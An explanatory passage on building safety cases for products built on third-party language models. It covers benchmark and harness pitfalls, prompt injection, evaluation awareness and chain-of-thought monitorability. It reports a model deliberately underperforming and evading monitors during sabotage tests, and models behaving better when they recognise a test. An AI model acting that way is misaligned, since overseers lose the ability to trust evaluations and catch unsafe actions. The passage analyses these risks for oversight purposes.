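Published work on the most capable, or *frontier*, models gives little help to a customer using a model trained by someone else. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers the companies that develop the models and excludes firms that build products on them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks. These do not include failures such as a missed stop sign, so the operator has to analyse those itself.

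### When the performance measure is at fault

Customers usually judge a general-purpose model by its scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks. The claim that the measure suits the requirement then depends on tasks and marking that someone else designed.

Faulty marking changes the meaning of a score. Suppose a benchmark asks models to repair 500 faulty programs and runs automatic tests on each repair. If p is the share of repairs that are right, a the share of right repairs that the tests accept, and b the share of wrong repairs that they accept, then

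expected score = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a is 90% and b is 15%. A model that makes 80% of the repairs correctly will score about 75%, and a perfect model about 90%. A score of 96% is more than four standard errors above a perfect model's expected score, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The problems and their accepted solutions may have been in the model's training data, which would let it reproduce the exact repair that a faulty test accepts. A score this high would be a reason to distrust the benchmark, and a customer could learn little from it about how well the model repairs new programs.

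The software around the model, called the *harness*, also affects the score. It passes tasks to the model and controls what the model can see of its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives an example. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with people. It tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

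| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, and each is the best of six. At the same "high" setting, the gap is larger, at 45 percentage points. Whether more reasoning effort helps the model also depends on the harness. It makes a large but uneven difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the Provider Adapter.

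Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its supplier designed for it. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how one such comparison, of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

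OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI recommends using its settings to compare models. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but ARC Prize's later results confirm that the harness has a large effect on scores.

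The right test set-up depends on the claim. To claim that the complaint reader works, the operator should test it with the exact harness, prompt and effort setting it will use in service. To claim that a model *can't* do something dangerous, a tester should use the set-up in which the model performs best, because a poor harness would make the model look safer than it is.

A reviewer also has to know what a percentage score measures. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is closer to human performance than it looks. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent real-world complexity. Even a score of 99.9% is therefore no evidence of how well Astra would read complaints.

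### Robustness to prompts

Changing the wording of the prompt changes the complaint reader's conditions of use, much as rain does for the detector. Suppose the operator tries 20 wordings of the same instruction, and recall is 99% with 18 of them and 90% with the other two (invented figures). The average of 98.1% meets the requirement, but it isn't the recall of any single wording. If the operator settles on one wording, it needs to test that wording on new complaints, because choosing the best of 20 prompts inflates the score of the one chosen. If every employee writes their own prompt, the two bad wordings matter more than the average.

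Conversations are harder to test than single requests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* covers a paper that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2026. Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, and wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A model may respond properly at first but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. The complaint reader avoids this problem if the operator starts a new conversation for every complaint.

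Some people will also try to make the model misbehave, by talking it into breaking its rules or by hiding instructions in text it has to read, such as a complaint. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to both than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence includes offline tests, attacks by internal and external testers, and repeats of attacks that worked in the past.

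A customer could hardly produce this supplier evidence, but it supports only a claim that the model improved, and an improved model can still fall short of what the customer needs. Attackers also choose their inputs after seeing which ones fail, so their success rate last month doesn't predict next month's. The operator should therefore limit the damage from a successful attack. It could let the model flag complaints but not delete them, and have people read a random sample of the unflagged ones. If a sample of 299 contains no missed signs, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the unflagged complaints describe one.

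### Models that recognise a test

Every sample size in a safety case depends on the model treating a test input like any other input. But a language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The stop-sign team can avoid the quirks of synthetic rain by filming real rain, but an artificial test of a language model can contain many subtle clues, and nobody knows them all.

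Suppose a model takes no unsafe action in 3,000 independent tests. The usual calculation gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of unsafe actions, with 95% confidence. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves better in those, only the other 300 are evidence of its behaviour in use, and the limit rises to 1%. Of any further tests of the same kind, only the few that the model doesn't recognise would help lower the limit.

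The testers also have to find out how many tests the model recognised. Sometimes it writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, but it may respond to the clues without mentioning them. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to counter both forms of recognition, including *white-box* access to the model's internals. They can then alter the model's internal signals during a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research evaluates models and would benefit from such access, but its argument holds because someone who sees only the text can't detect recognition that leaves no trace in it. A customer without the weights has to rely on the supplier or on an evaluator the supplier gives access to.

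A test can also misrepresent how a model behaves in use even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw a new kind of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and restored limited access. The existing tests had failed one of the four questions for a reviewer, the one about cases that nobody tested. OpenAI presents the episode as support for releasing models in stages, which is fair as long as the early stages give the model little power to do harm.

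### How far to rely on written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An author who uses this text to argue that a model is interpretable still needs a testable claim, because the text may not faithfully explain the answer.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors, which may be people or programs, can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Testers can measure monitorability much as they would measure the performance of a sign detector. They mix runs in which the model is known to have done something wrong with ordinary runs, then count how many of the bad runs the monitor finds and how many false alarms it raises.

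In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the release's technical document as describing a "substantial decrease". According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection when told to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

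OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

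The last figure is hard to interpret next to the others. If the flags came from a monitor that reads the reasoning, a drop in flags could mean less misbehaviour or a less effective monitor. Suppose the old model takes 100 unsafe actions and the monitor catches 80. If the new model gets 40 flags, it could have taken 50 unsafe actions with the monitor still catching 80% of them, or 100 with the monitor catching only 40%. A reviewer should ask for the monitor's recall on each model before accepting the comparison.

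If a model writes in its reasoning that it is about to skip a safety check, the monitor still has good grounds to stop it. But reasoning that looks harmless is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and it gets weaker as monitorability falls. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Outsiders may see even less. In ARC Prize's independent tests, Astra scored highest, at 99.9%, with a harness that raised its score but preserved a hidden reasoning state. The testers could not read that state, so they had less to inspect than in the other set-ups.

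Future models may be designed in ways that make their reasoning harder to monitor. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, a network that passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its computing without writing out the steps. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people can't read any of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A customer can't change the design, but it can ask for monitorability results with each new version and review its safety case if they drop sharply.

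### Newer proposals for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for safety cases that cover part of a model's training. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewards the model for success at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

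According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, and should penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should attack their own *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which models train, to find ways out before a model does. They should keep tamper-proof records of what the model did, and run live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.

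One guideline for protecting the evidence for interpretability is that the programs that grade the model's work should not see its written reasoning. If a grader penalised every mention of cheating, the model could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. A customer can ask the supplier whether it followed this guideline, and the answer is process evidence, like an entry in a development log.

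These proposals move the three properties away from the model and towards the safeguards around it:

| Property | York pattern of 2020 | OpenAI's guidelines of 2026 | What the operator must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performant | The model reaches required values in its task | The monitor catches a high share of unsafe actions | The complaint reader flags enough of the right complaints |
| Robust | The model keeps performing in changed conditions | The sandbox withstands attacks, and developers track test recognition | It copes with unusual and malicious complaints |
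| Interpretable | People can analyse the model's outputs | The reasoning stays useful to monitors | Staff can check why a complaint has no flag |

The shift makes sense when nobody can list the model's tasks, because a monitor or a sandbox has a narrower job that testers can define. But the safeguards need their own confidence arguments, which have some of the same problems. For example, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning depends on the property that fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

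OpenAI's guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it could go to outside customers. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and gives more weight to the model's own behaviour later. OpenAI does most of the reviews itself, and a customer that wants to cite them should ask to see the evidence as well as the decision.

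Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at York, base their approach to frontier models on how safety engineers already work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they treat a safety case as being about deployment in a given context, so a case for a training run can be only one part of the argument.

Defining the context may be the hardest step. Long (2026), a PhD student among York's safety researchers, describes the method in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then argue that it is safe in stated conditions and, usually, for its intended use. He argues that it isn't clear how to apply these methods to highly capable AI. For the complaint reader, the boundary is easy to draw, with the prompt, the model and the flagging software inside and the passengers outside. For a model that can write and run its own programs on the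 internet, it is hard to say where the system ends or which conditions it will meet.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes plans that let companies deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that it is safe. His main objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgements while companies press them to approve, so that dangerous models are deployed with their approval. He also objects that blocking deployment does nothing about model theft and may come too late.

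OpenAI's guidelines partly address the point about timing, since they require documentation before training continues. They don't address the main objection, which OpenAI nearly concedes in its admission about rigour. The objection is much weaker for a narrow use such as the complaint reader, because the operator only has to show that a missed complaint can't do much harm and that the reader misses few of them, not that the language model is safe in general. If the operator later lets the same model send instructions to the vehicles, that argument no longer holds, and the old test results aren't enough to restore it.
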